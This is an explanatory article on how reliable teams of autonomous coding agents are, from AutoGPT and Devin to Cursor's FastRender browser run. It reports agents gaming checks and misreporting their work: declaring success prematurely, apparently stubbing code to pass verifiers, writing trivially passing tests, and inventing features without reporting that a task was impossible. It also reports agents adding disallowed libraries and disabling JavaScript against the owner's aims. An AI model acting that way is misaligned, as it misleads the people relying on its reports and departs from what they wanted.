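# Teams of AI agents that build software unattended, and how reliable they have become

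## What an overnight agent run is and how its reliability is measured

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in a loop, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. Developers can give a project to one or more agents in the evening and look at the result the next day. An overnight run lasts roughly eight to twelve hours, during which nobody corrects or prompts the agents. The run's value depends on how often the agents make mistakes, and at least as much on how often those mistakes are caught before later work builds on them.

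### The loop and the harness

A language model by itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that text into actions. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool request.

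Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives a small example in which a user asks the model to fix failing tests in a file called auth.ts. On the first pass, the model runs the tests through the harness, and three fail. On the second, it reads the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and they all pass. On the fourth, it sends the user a closing message. An overnight run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

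The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. The basic design doesn't check whether the work is finished, so an agent that stops too early ends the run the same way as a successful one, with a message reporting success. Engineers call this premature completion. A harness can guard against it, for instance by running the tests whenever the agent tries to stop and making it continue if they fail. Harnesses also cap spending, block dangerous commands and restart an agent after a crash.

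### Projects larger than one context window

Every file the agent reads and every line of command output stays in the prompt, so the prompt keeps growing. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run will fill it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a summary once the prompt passes a set length, and the agent continues from there. Summaries lose information, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may disappear. It advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads.

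*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a widely copied script called the Ralph loop. The script picks the next unfinished task from a list, starts an agent with an empty context window, runs the tests, records the outcome in a progress file, updates the list and repeats. Each agent has no memory of the previous one, so it reads the state of the project from files on disk.

Several agents can also work on a project at once. A planner divides the work into tasks, and each task goes to a worker that carries it out in its own context window and returns only a short summary of what it did. This way, the whole project doesn't have to fit in one context window. But because no single agent has seen the whole project, pieces that work separately may not fit together.

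### One feature, from request to merged code

*The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) shows how agents divide the work of adding search to a small bookmarks manager called Link Shelf. A lead agent starts one agent for the back end, which looks up bookmarks in the database, one for the front end, which displays the search box, and one for the tests. The test agent has to wait until the back end exists. Meanwhile, the back-end agent sends the front-end agent the exact format of search requests and replies, so that both agents write code that uses the same format.

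The program's files are in a repository, a folder that also keeps the full history of changes. An agent saves a set of edits to that history as a commit. Agents editing the same copy of the files could overwrite each other's work, so many harnesses give each agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. When these copies are later combined, version-control software automatically merges edits to different parts of a file. If two agents have changed the same lines in different ways, the software reports a merge conflict, and a person or another agent must decide what the lines should be.

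A merge without conflicts can still produce broken software. Suppose the front end sends the search word under the name "q" and the back end reads it under the name "query". The two names are in different files, so the merge succeeds, but the search box finds nothing. Catching this requires a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the product and check that it behaves as it should. One test might save three bookmarks, search for a word that occurs in only one title, and check that the search returns exactly one result.

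A good test suite has to check both that new behaviour works and that existing behaviour still does. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents extend one feature in stages, checks the new behaviour with tests that fail before a change and pass after it, and the existing behaviour with tests that pass both before and after. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work, for example when search works but saving a bookmark no longer does.

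When the pieces are ready, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its commits into the main version. A server then builds the program and runs the test suite on the proposed change, which is called continuous integration. In an ordinary team, a colleague also reads the change before merging it. Overnight there is no colleague, so the run relies on the verifier instead, meaning the tests and other automatic checks that determine whether work is correct. The agents have often written part of the verifier themselves, and Osmani points out that agents can write tests that are technically valid but miss the cases that matter.

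### How long, how hard, how often right

Reports of long runs often mix up three measures that should be kept separate: the hours an agent worked, the time a person would need for the same task, and the chance that the result is correct. In one of Osmani's examples, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 took a few days to build a Boltzmann solver, a program used in cosmology, whose output agreed with that of an established program to within one percent. Osmani estimates that the work would have taken a researcher months to years. Because this was a single success, it is almost no evidence of how often the model would succeed if it tried the task again.

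Running time is the weakest of these figures as evidence of ability, since an agent can spend all night repeating a failed repair. The time a person would need for the task is a better guide to its difficulty. The research organisation METR used this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. For agents of that period, the length at which they succeeded four times in five was four to six times shorter, so any claim that an agent "can do" an eight-hour task needs a success rate.

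### How errors accumulate

A simple calculation shows why long projects are hard even for an agent that is nearly always right. If a project has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure spoils the whole project, then the project succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 100, that is 0.6%. The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects itself (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*).

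The calculation can also include self-correction. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, a step succeeds if the agent gets it right at first, with probability p, or gets it wrong and then repairs it, with probability (1 − p)r. The chance of success per step is therefore p + (1 − p)r. With r = 0.9, self-correction raises this chance from 95% to 99.5%, and the chance that the whole project succeeds from 0.6% to about 61%.

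| Share of errors repaired (r) | Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 8% | 27 |
| 0.7 | 0.985 | 22% | 46 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 61% | 138 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 95% | 1,386 |

The last rows matter most for overnight work. An agent that repairs 99% of its errors instead of 90% can handle a project ten times as long, even though it makes errors just as often. Real runs do depend on repair. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents on the command line, found that 71% of successful runs included at least one error.

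In practice, r depends on the kind of error. *LH-Bench* (2026) followed agents through 96 attempts to turn web designs into working code and counted 590 errors, of which the agents recovered from 70.3%. They repaired 30 of 33 syntax errors and all 11 build errors, where a compiler or similar tool reports what is wrong, but only one of six configuration errors, where the messages were ambiguous. Some categories contain few errors, and the counts include only errors that left a trace in the record of the run. Agents do much worse with mistakes that trigger no warning. Wang and colleagues found that after an agent had failed one stage of a feature, it never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. An r of 0.05 would raise the 0.6% in the example only to about 0.8%.

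None of this is a forecast, because real steps are not independent. Later code calls earlier code, so one hidden defect can spoil many steps. Mistakes in the conversation history can also lead to new ones. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the history. The models made more new errors when the history contained more wrong answers. Models that reason at length before answering were mostly unaffected.

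When steps depend on each other, the formula can underestimate reliability as well as overestimate it. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents chains of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase and found that a step passed 70.2% of the time after a success and 14.1% after a failure. Their strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of all steps. If the steps were independent, it would complete about 6% of five-step chains, the shortest in the set, and about 1% of eight-step chains. It completed 18.5% of all chains because its failures were concentrated in some chains, leaving others with none.

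The same difficulty affects attempts to extrapolate from measured success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in a task. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success, and the task an agent completes 99% of the time is about one seventieth as long as the one it completes half the time. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had replaced the constant rate with one that falls during a task. He also noted that two curves with a similar fit to the data gave estimates twentyfold apart for the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that such curves cannot establish a falling rate. Each task could have a constant rate, and the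 average would still appear to fall because some tasks are harder than others. Separating the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same tasks. At present there is no well-founded way to extrapolate to the near-certainty that a person would want before leaving an agent to run overnight.

### What counts as success

Measuring reliability requires checking the software rather than the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. For code, the equivalent check is usually a test suite that the agent has not seen.

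Evaluators can score success against such a check in several ways. The solve rate, or pass@1, is the share of single attempts that pass the check completely. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. An agent that succeeds on a task three times in four will succeed at least once in three attempts 98% of the time, but in all three only 42% of the time. Partial credit counts the parts of a task that pass, even if the whole task fails.

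These choices change how reliable an agent appears. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 had a solve rate of 18.5%. That rises to 31.9% if one success in four attempts is enough, and to 56.8% if each step counts separately. Four independent attempts at 18.5% would produce at least one success 56% of the time. The 31.9% figure is lower because the model tends to fail the same tasks again, so running four copies overnight gives less than four times the chance of success.

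For someone who plans to use the result in the morning, the most relevant figure is the solve rate on tasks like their own. Pass@k matters only if they can run the agent several times and have a verifier good enough to pick out a correct program; without one, they can't tell which program to use. A team that depends on a fresh result every working day should look at pass^k, since an agent with a 75% solve rate gets through a five-day week without a failure only about 24% of the time. Partial credit has some value to a developer who intends to finish the job by hand, provided the tests show which parts are sound. Otherwise, the developer has to read all of the code to find out.

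## Early demonstrations, 2023 to 2025: AutoGPT, ChatDev, MetaGPT and Devin

The first widely used programs that let a language model pursue a goal by itself appeared in spring 2023, and by the end of 2024 a company was selling one as a software engineer. These systems ran on models several generations older than those of late 2026, and measured performance has since improved so much that their success rates are a poor guide to current agents. They are still useful as a baseline because most of them had only weak checks on their own work, and the resulting errors are easy to see.

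### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

BabyAGI was a short script by Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, who told Fast Company Middle East that he modeled it on his own routine of working through a to-do list by day and reordering it at night. The user supplied an objective and a first task. The script sent the task to a language model with the results of similar earlier tasks. It saved the answer in a vector database, which stores each text as a list of numbers so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. It then prompted the model to suggest new tasks based on the answer, prompted it again to rank the list by priority, and took the next task from the top.

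This loop had no check for whether the objective had been reached. The model kept adding tasks, and the script ran until the user stopped it. Nakajima warned users in the instructions about leaving it on.

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. The project's own description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, called it an experiment in chaining the "thoughts" of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to reach whatever goal the user set. It ran in essentially the same loop as today's coding agents. At each step the model gave its reasoning, a plan and one command, such as searching the web or saving a file, which AutoGPT then carried out. But AutoGPT had no built-in verifier, so the model judged its own progress.

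Users soon found that runs kept repeating the same work. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), which a few web pages would fill. Once the record of a finished subtask had dropped out of the prompt, the model often started that subtask again. The stored memory helped only if the search returned the right entry. Runs also drifted from their goals, because each new subtask was based on the latest result, and a mistaken result led to more mistaken subtasks.

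At GPT-4's lowest price, 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written, a step that read 6,000 tokens and wrote 500 cost 21 cents. A hundred such steps cost $21, whether or not they achieved anything. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) compared AutoGPT with other systems on seven small programming tasks, including the games Snake and 2048. AutoGPT didn't produce a single working program, although the comparison came from the makers of MetaGPT, a rival system.

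### Simulated software companies

ChatDev and MetaGPT, both from summer 2023, replaced the open-ended task list with a procedure borrowed from software companies. Each gave several agents different job titles and passed the work from one to the next in a fixed order.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides design, coding and testing into a chain of conversations between two agents at a time. The agents' roles include chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. In each conversation, one agent gives instructions and the other proposes a solution. The conversation ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase, which keeps the prompts short but means later agents never see the discussion behind a decision. To reduce guessing, Qian and colleagues also told the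 agent proposing a solution to ask for missing details first, such as the exact name of a software library.

MetaGPT's agents exchange documents rather than conversing freely. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a list of files and interfaces, a project manager assigns the files, engineers write the code and a tester writes tests. The documents go into a shared pool, and each agent takes the kinds its role needs. Hong and colleagues compared free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message gets distorted as it passes from person to person, and expected fixed formats to prevent the distortion. The engineer agent also runs its own tests and gets up to three attempts to repair the code.

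Both papers include evidence that the roles helped. When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from ChatDev, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Hong and colleagues found that an engineer agent alone wrote code that didn't work, while four roles produced flawless programs and raised the cost from $0.92 to $1.39. The second comparison covered only two tasks. Adding agents also changed the number of steps and the amount of planning, so the comparison can't show that multiple agents were necessary.

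The programs were tiny. Each paper also ranked its own system first:

| | Test by Qian and colleagues | Test by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Drawn from 1,200 short software descriptions | 7 small programs |
| Measure | Share of programs that run | Human rating from 1 (fails) to 4 (flawless) |
| ChatDev | 88% | 2.25 |
| MetaGPT | 41% | 3.75 |
| Average length, ChatDev | 144 lines | 78 lines |
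| Average length, MetaGPT | 153 lines | 251 lines |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the underlying models. Qian and colleagues ran every system on GPT-3.5, whereas MetaGPT's best results used GPT-4. MetaGPT's procedure evidently couldn't make up for a weak model, because in a separate test on five tasks, Hong and colleagues found that its rating fell from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5, and to 1.4 with an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

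### Programs that ran but did not work

The 88% for ChatDev is the share of its programs that Qian and colleagues counted as executable, which required only that a program compile and start. They counted a program as complete if it contained no placeholders, which are stubs marking code still to be written, and only 56% of the programs met that condition. Between 44% and 56% of the programs therefore met both conditions. Neither condition tests what a program does once it starts, so a Snake game that opens a window but ignores the arrow keys could meet both.

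A third measure, consistency, was meant to show whether the code matched the request. It compares the general meaning of the two texts, so a broken program can score well if it is about the right subject. ChatDev, MetaGPT and a simpler single-agent system all scored between 0.76 and 0.80, although the share of their programs that ran varied from 36% to 88%.

Repair may also have had side effects. Between the end of ChatDev's coding phase and the end of testing, the share of programs that ran rose from 74% to 88%, while the share without placeholders fell from 62.5% to 56%. Perhaps some repairs got a program running by replacing faulty code with a stub, which would be enough to satisfy a verifier that only checks whether the program starts.

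The human ratings in *MetaGPT* come closer to measuring correctness, but they cover only seven tasks. An earlier version of the system, in which the engineer agent could not run its code, scored 3.67 on those seven and 3.36 on the full set of 70. The tests that MetaGPT wrote for its own code offered limited protection against errors. One published example, for a colour picker, stores a colour in the program and then checks that the program returns the same colour, so it would pass even if clicking the button did nothing.

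Qian and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They reported that vague requests produced very basic games, and that programs meant to manage information sometimes returned fixed values instead of querying a database. They considered the technology better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications.

### How the teams failed

Two years later, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test by measuring whether systems completed their tasks. ChatDev succeeded on 33.3% of small programming projects and MetaGPT on 40%. The study's main purpose was to find out why the systems failed.

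Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces, the full written records of runs, from seven systems. ChatDev, MetaGPT and HyperAgent write or repair software. AG2 solved mathematics problems in these tests, and AppWorld, Magentic-One and OpenManus handle more general tasks, such as operating apps or searching the web. The results therefore describe agent teams in general, though software makes up a large part of the sample.

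*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases its failure categories on 150 traces, which human experts read closely without choosing the categories beforehand. Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the large collection using the finished definitions. Its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77, so small differences between the shares below don't mean much.

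The study sorts failures into 14 modes, grouped into three categories. The shares are percentages of all labelled failures, not of runs, and a run can contain several failures.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | An agent redoes a step it has already finished | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
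| | Disobeying the task specification | The work violates a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent context disappears and the work reverts to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent does something other than what it had reasoned it should do | 13.2% |
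| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is missing | 6.8% |
| | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent receives advice and doesn't use it | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | An agent doesn't pass on something another agent needs | 0.85% |
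| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves out something important | 8.2% |
| | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2% |

Failing to recognise the end of a task was twice as common as stopping too early. Together with repeating steps, it made up 28% of all failures, so fixed procedures had not eliminated the loops seen in AutoGPT.

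In several of the examples, the checks were too shallow. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, but no agent had tested it against the rules of chess, and it had faults when it ran. In another run, an agent operating a phone app had information that the login name had to be a phone number but didn't pass it to the agent in charge, which kept trying to log in with the wrong name.

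The evidence doesn't show that teamwork caused the failures in the second category, despite its name. A lone agent can also repeat a step, wander from the goal or act against its own reasoning. Only two of the category's failure types, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, require a second agent by definition, and they account for less than 3% of failures. The study didn't run a single agent on the same tasks and label its failures the same way, so it can't separate the effect of the team from that of the model.

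Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev while keeping the same model, GPT-4o. Rewriting the role descriptions so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it raised the success rate on small programming projects from 25.0% to 34.4%. A separate version with a new structure reached 40.6% by repeating rounds of revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the work had met every review. The three rates match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so chance could account for a good part of the gains. In AG2, better prompts raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 85% to about 90% with GPT-4, while a new structure made little difference.

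Better organisation seems to have helped, but even the best version of ChatDev failed on most of these small projects. Its final check still relied on a language model to assess code that the same model had written.

### Devin and the month at Answer.AI

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. Users gave it tasks through the workplace chat program Slack, and it worked on its own computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line. A launch video showed it completing a job from the freelancing site Upwork without human help. Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports and requests in open-source projects. This was about three times the rate of earlier systems.

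Cognition opened Devin to all customers on 10 December 2024. The most detailed outside account appeared a month later, when Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, described how their company, Answer.AI, had tried it on 20 tasks. They listed every one with its outcome, which allows a count by type:

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
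| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

The trial began well. Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human help. It also built a small program to check claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, using instructions sent entirely from a phone. The third success was a set of research notes whose sample code was good enough as a sketch but not entirely right, so only two of the three would count under a strict standard of working software.

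Some failures took far longer than the successes. One team member asked for several applications in a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway doesn't allow. Devin spent more than a day on the task, invented features that didn't exist, and never reported that the request was impossible. The team classed the result as inconclusive rather than a failure. Another team member worked with Devin for several hours on a feature to detect conflicts between user input and a database, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

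Other results looked right at first. Devin produced a colour theme for a web page, but the theme had no effect, and the colours on the page came from the default theme. An agent that checked only whether the page loaded would have reported success. Devin also produced a set of documentation files that seemed complete, but a closer look showed that it had ignored the requested format and added a software library the project didn't need.

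With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The tasks may also have been harder than average, since three of the failures involved nbdev, an unusual tool that Answer.AI relies on to build software from notebooks. The same people chose the tasks, gave the instructions and judged the results. Still, these were tasks the team actually wanted done, so they are better evidence of everyday use than a launch video.

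The team could find no pattern in which tasks Devin completed, and this was more damaging than the low success rate. If Devin had reliably handled one kind of task, they could have given it only that kind. Instead, tasks resembling the early successes failed in new ways, so someone had to inspect every result. Answer.AI went back to tools in which the developer directs each step.

A developer at Liquid AI reported in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) that the company had kept its subscription after an initial disappointment. The developer had learned to expect Devin to finish 30% to 50% of the work and to break large functions into small ones that it could test one at a time. This personal estimate describes a supervised assistant that could not be relied on to work unattended overnight.

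### A checklist for later cases

The early failures can serve as a checklist for examining the logs and finished software of a later run. The list includes both model errors and harness weaknesses, because the records often don't clearly distinguish the two.

- Repetition. The agent repeats a finished task or a failed repair without having learned anything new in between.
- Drift. The work moves away from the original request, or the agent adds features that nobody asked for.
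- Lost information. A requirement or decision from earlier in the run is missing from later work, either because it dropped out of the context window or because one agent didn't pass it on.
- Stopping at the wrong time. The agent reports success with work outstanding (premature completion), or carries on after the task is done.
- Pursuing the impossible. The agent meets an obstacle that it can't remove and keeps trying instead of reporting it.
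- Hollow code. The program starts, but placeholders or fixed values stand where a working function should be.
- Weak verification. All the checks pass, and the software still fails when a person uses it as intended.
- Poor fit with existing code. The agent ignores the project's conventions, adds needless libraries or writes code so complicated that the owners can't maintain it.
- Expensive rescue. People spend more time understanding and repairing the result than they would have needed to write it themselves.
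- Unpredictable success. Similar tasks, or repeated attempts at the same task, turn out differently, and nobody can say beforehand which will work.

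## Cursor's web browser: planners and workers running for a week

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, released the source code of a web browser that hundreds of agents had worked on for about a week with nobody steering them. Wilson Lin, an engineer there, had started the project, called FastRender, two months earlier. He announced the browser in January in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. His *Towards self-driving codebases*, from February, describes the designs that preceded the final one and what went wrong with each.

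A browser reads HTML, which gives a page its text and structure, and applies CSS, the rules for its appearance. It then works out where everything goes, draws it, and runs JavaScript, the programming language that makes pages interactive. Lin says in Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that he chose a browser because browsers are extremely complex but closely specified by public standards, and because anyone can see whether a page looks right. He wanted to study how large teams of agents behave, and never meant the browser to compete with Chrome.

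### From one agent to twenty

Lin first had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write a detailed plan for a browser engine without JavaScript, then repeatedly told it to keep going. The model wrote small pieces of code well, but it lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on complicated details and often stopped to declare success with most of the work unfinished. Lin then had the agent map the dependencies between tasks, and manually started agents on those that could run in parallel. They produced more code, but the results were not much better, because they couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

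Switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and later GPT-5.2, helped because these models followed instructions more precisely. The harness could now build a simple browser without JavaScript, but a single agent would have taken far too long to build a complete one. Lin wanted to know whether ten times the computing power would bring ten times the progress.

In the first team, all agents had the same role. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, the harness required an agent to take a lock before changing the file, and the others had to wait until it released the lock. But agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking it.

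Even when the locks worked properly, 20 agents did only as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting. For example, if each agent needs the lock for a third of its working time, a team of any size can do at most three agents' worth of work.

Lin next let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with no agent in charge, they all chose small, safe changes and none took responsibility for the hard parts. Agents without a coordinator don't always fail this way, since sixteen of them wrote a C compiler at Anthropic.

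### Putting one agent in charge

The next design had fixed roles. A planner set out the approach and the expected results, and an executor carried out the plan by assigning tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a separate judge decided whether the work was complete or needed another round. Workers could now concentrate on narrow tasks while one agent oversaw the whole project.

This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. The plan was also fixed at the start of a round, so the system couldn't adjust when workers discovered a problem. Some agents went in unhelpful directions until the next round.

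Lin therefore merged the planner into the executor, which now ran continuously and could change its plan or start new workers at any time. To keep agents from drifting, Lin had them rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, compact their history when necessary, and question earlier assumptions. Lin also removed the judge, because agents seemed reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do.

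The continuous executor then paused at random, stopped running agents, wrote code itself and would not create more than a few narrow tasks. It also failed to merge workers' changes properly and declared the project finished before it was. Lin blamed the number of jobs it had, which included planning, research, supervising workers, reviewing and editing code, merging, and deciding when to stop. Removing the judge may also have contributed, since that left the executor to assess its own work.

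### The final design

Lin's answer was to separate planning from coding completely and to let planners divide their own work:

1. A root planner receives the user's instructions, examines the current code and creates specific tasks. It writes no code, and it doesn't know which worker takes a task, or whether any worker has.
2. When part of the project is large enough to divide, the planner starts a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part. Subplanners can start subplanners of their own, so the design is recursive.
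3. A worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the repository. It knows nothing of the wider system and doesn't communicate with other agents while it works.
4. The worker then writes a handoff, a report on what it did, including concerns, discoveries and departures from the task. The harness delivers this to the planner that created the task.
5. The planner fetches the latest code and decides what to do next. Even a planner that had considered its part finished can start again when a handoff arrives.

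Lin showed Willison one such team working on CSS. Subplanners under the root planner were responsible for areas such as parsing style sheets and matching rules to the parts of a page. Workers had narrower jobs, such as fixing how one package handled namespaces. After nearly 46 hours, the run had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 completed.

Dividing the work this way keeps each agent's context small. But a handoff can include only what the worker detected, so a mistake the worker missed reaches the planner only if something else exposes it.

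An earlier version also had an integrator, an agent that checked every worker's changes and merged them. Hundreds of workers had to wait for this one agent. At the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, it would have had 3.6 seconds for each commit. Lin removed the integrator and let workers merge their own changes. According to Lin, most commits caused no conflict, because the planners gave workers tasks that rarely overlapped.

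The browser run may not have used exactly this design. In January, Lin described planners, subplanners and workers, but also a judge that ended each cycle, and listed waking planners when their tasks finished as a future improvement. In the design Lin described in February, handoffs wake the planners and there is no judge. The models also changed along the way, so it would take a controlled comparison to show how much of the improvement came from the team structure.

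### Speed before correctness

The system ran for a week without intervention, peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and made 10 million tool calls. Lin told Willison that around 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with about 300 on each large machine, and that the only way to intervene in a run was to stop it. The repository held nearly 30,000 commits by late January, which would average less than 180 an hour even if all of them came from that week.

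The agents could work at this speed only if they were allowed to commit broken code. When Lin required every commit to be correct, one typo or changed interface could halt the whole system, because many agents would leave their tasks to fix the same error and get in each other's way. Without that requirement, an agent could continue its task and leave the error to whoever was responsible for that code. Lin reported that errors appeared at a low, steady rate and didn't accumulate, because agents fixed them quickly. Since the code might still rarely be free of errors, Lin suggested having an agent regularly take a snapshot on a separate branch and repair it for release.

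The trade makes most sense for errors that a tool reports. FastRender's agents wrote in Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of mistake. They also had copies of the web standards and, in earlier versions, compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. But a poor design that compiles can go unnoticed while hundreds of workers build on it, even if the rate of compiler errors stays steady.

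### What the instructions left out

Because nobody could correct the agents during a run, gaps in the initial instructions had large effects. Lin had told them to implement the web standards, and they spent time on obscure features that few pages use. Lin had assumed they would make the browser reasonably fast, but they did so only after getting explicit targets and enforced time limits. They also failed to notice some memory leaks and deadlocks (programs stuck waiting for each other) that a person would have seen, so the harness needed tools to stop runaway processes. The first simple browser had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser.

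The instructions called for a browser built from scratch but didn't specify which existing libraries were off limits. Agents used several, sometimes as a temporary measure. One added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, rather than wait for other agents to finish writing the project's own. Another turned JavaScript off while the project's engine was unfinished. Both were sensible ways to complete a single task, but they left the browser further from what Lin had wanted.

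The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem. That run also split the code into many separate packages. The repository was badly broken at first, but the agents had it working again within a few days, and they spent much less time waiting for the compiler. This is some of the best evidence that the system could recover from a bad state, though it comes only from Cursor's own account.

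Lin also found that instructions banning unfinished code worked better than reminders to finish, and that asking for "20-100 tasks" produced far more ambitious plans than asking for many tasks.

### Outside developers try to build it

Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code didn't compile. The compiler gave 34 errors, recent continuous-integration runs had failed, and none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor hadn't identified a working version or explained how to run the browser. embedding-shapes suspected that the code had never compiled.

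The evidence didn't fully support that suspicion. 100 commits would take six minutes at the peak rate, and about half an hour at 180 an hour. A system that tolerates errors could easily be broken for that long, and Cursor's recording showed a version that ran. But the complaint was still fair, because anyone who had left such a team running overnight would have found a program that didn't compile, with no indication of which earlier version did. The clean branch that Lin later suggested would have solved this problem.

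Lin, posting on the forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the harness sometimes left the repository incomplete but later returned it to a working state, and that a newer snapshot had fixed the build. Other users asked whether agents or people had made the repairs. In another thread, one user pointed to a fix that involved Cursor's agent, while another found commits under several user names. The repair is therefore weak evidence that the agents could have fixed the build by themselves.

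The new version did run. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog entry with the same title as Cursor's announcement, Willison (2026) describes building it on a Mac and opening two pages. Both were legible and mostly correct, but the name on the browser tab was garbled, there was a huge plus sign near Google's search button, and a closing quotation mark appeared several times. Willison had predicted a browser written mostly by AI for 2029 and was surprised that agents could do this so soon.

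A second dispute was over whether the browser's rendering engine was built "from scratch", as Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had said. On Hacker News, nindalf pointed out that the project used the JavaScript engine QuickJS and the HTML and CSS parsers from Servo, an open-source browser engine. The developer of the layout library Taffy said FastRender relied on it for two of the main ways of arranging a page. Lin agreed that agents should have written some of these parts themselves, and began replacing them, but rejected the charge that the agents had only connected existing code. Agents were building the system that applies CSS rules, other layout methods and the drawing code, among other parts. The project's own JavaScript engine had started as a copy of an earlier personal project of Lin's. Users who tested the browser found that it ran no JavaScript, and Lin later confirmed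 to Willison that JavaScript was switched off.

The most serious criticism was of the design. Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of Servo, wrote in a reply to wilsonzlin that the central loop for updating a page didn't follow the web standards and that the design could never support a real browser engine. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, who found it impressive that the browser worked at all but called it badly bloated. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines of Rust, while Servo and another independent browser, Ladybird, did much more with about a million each.

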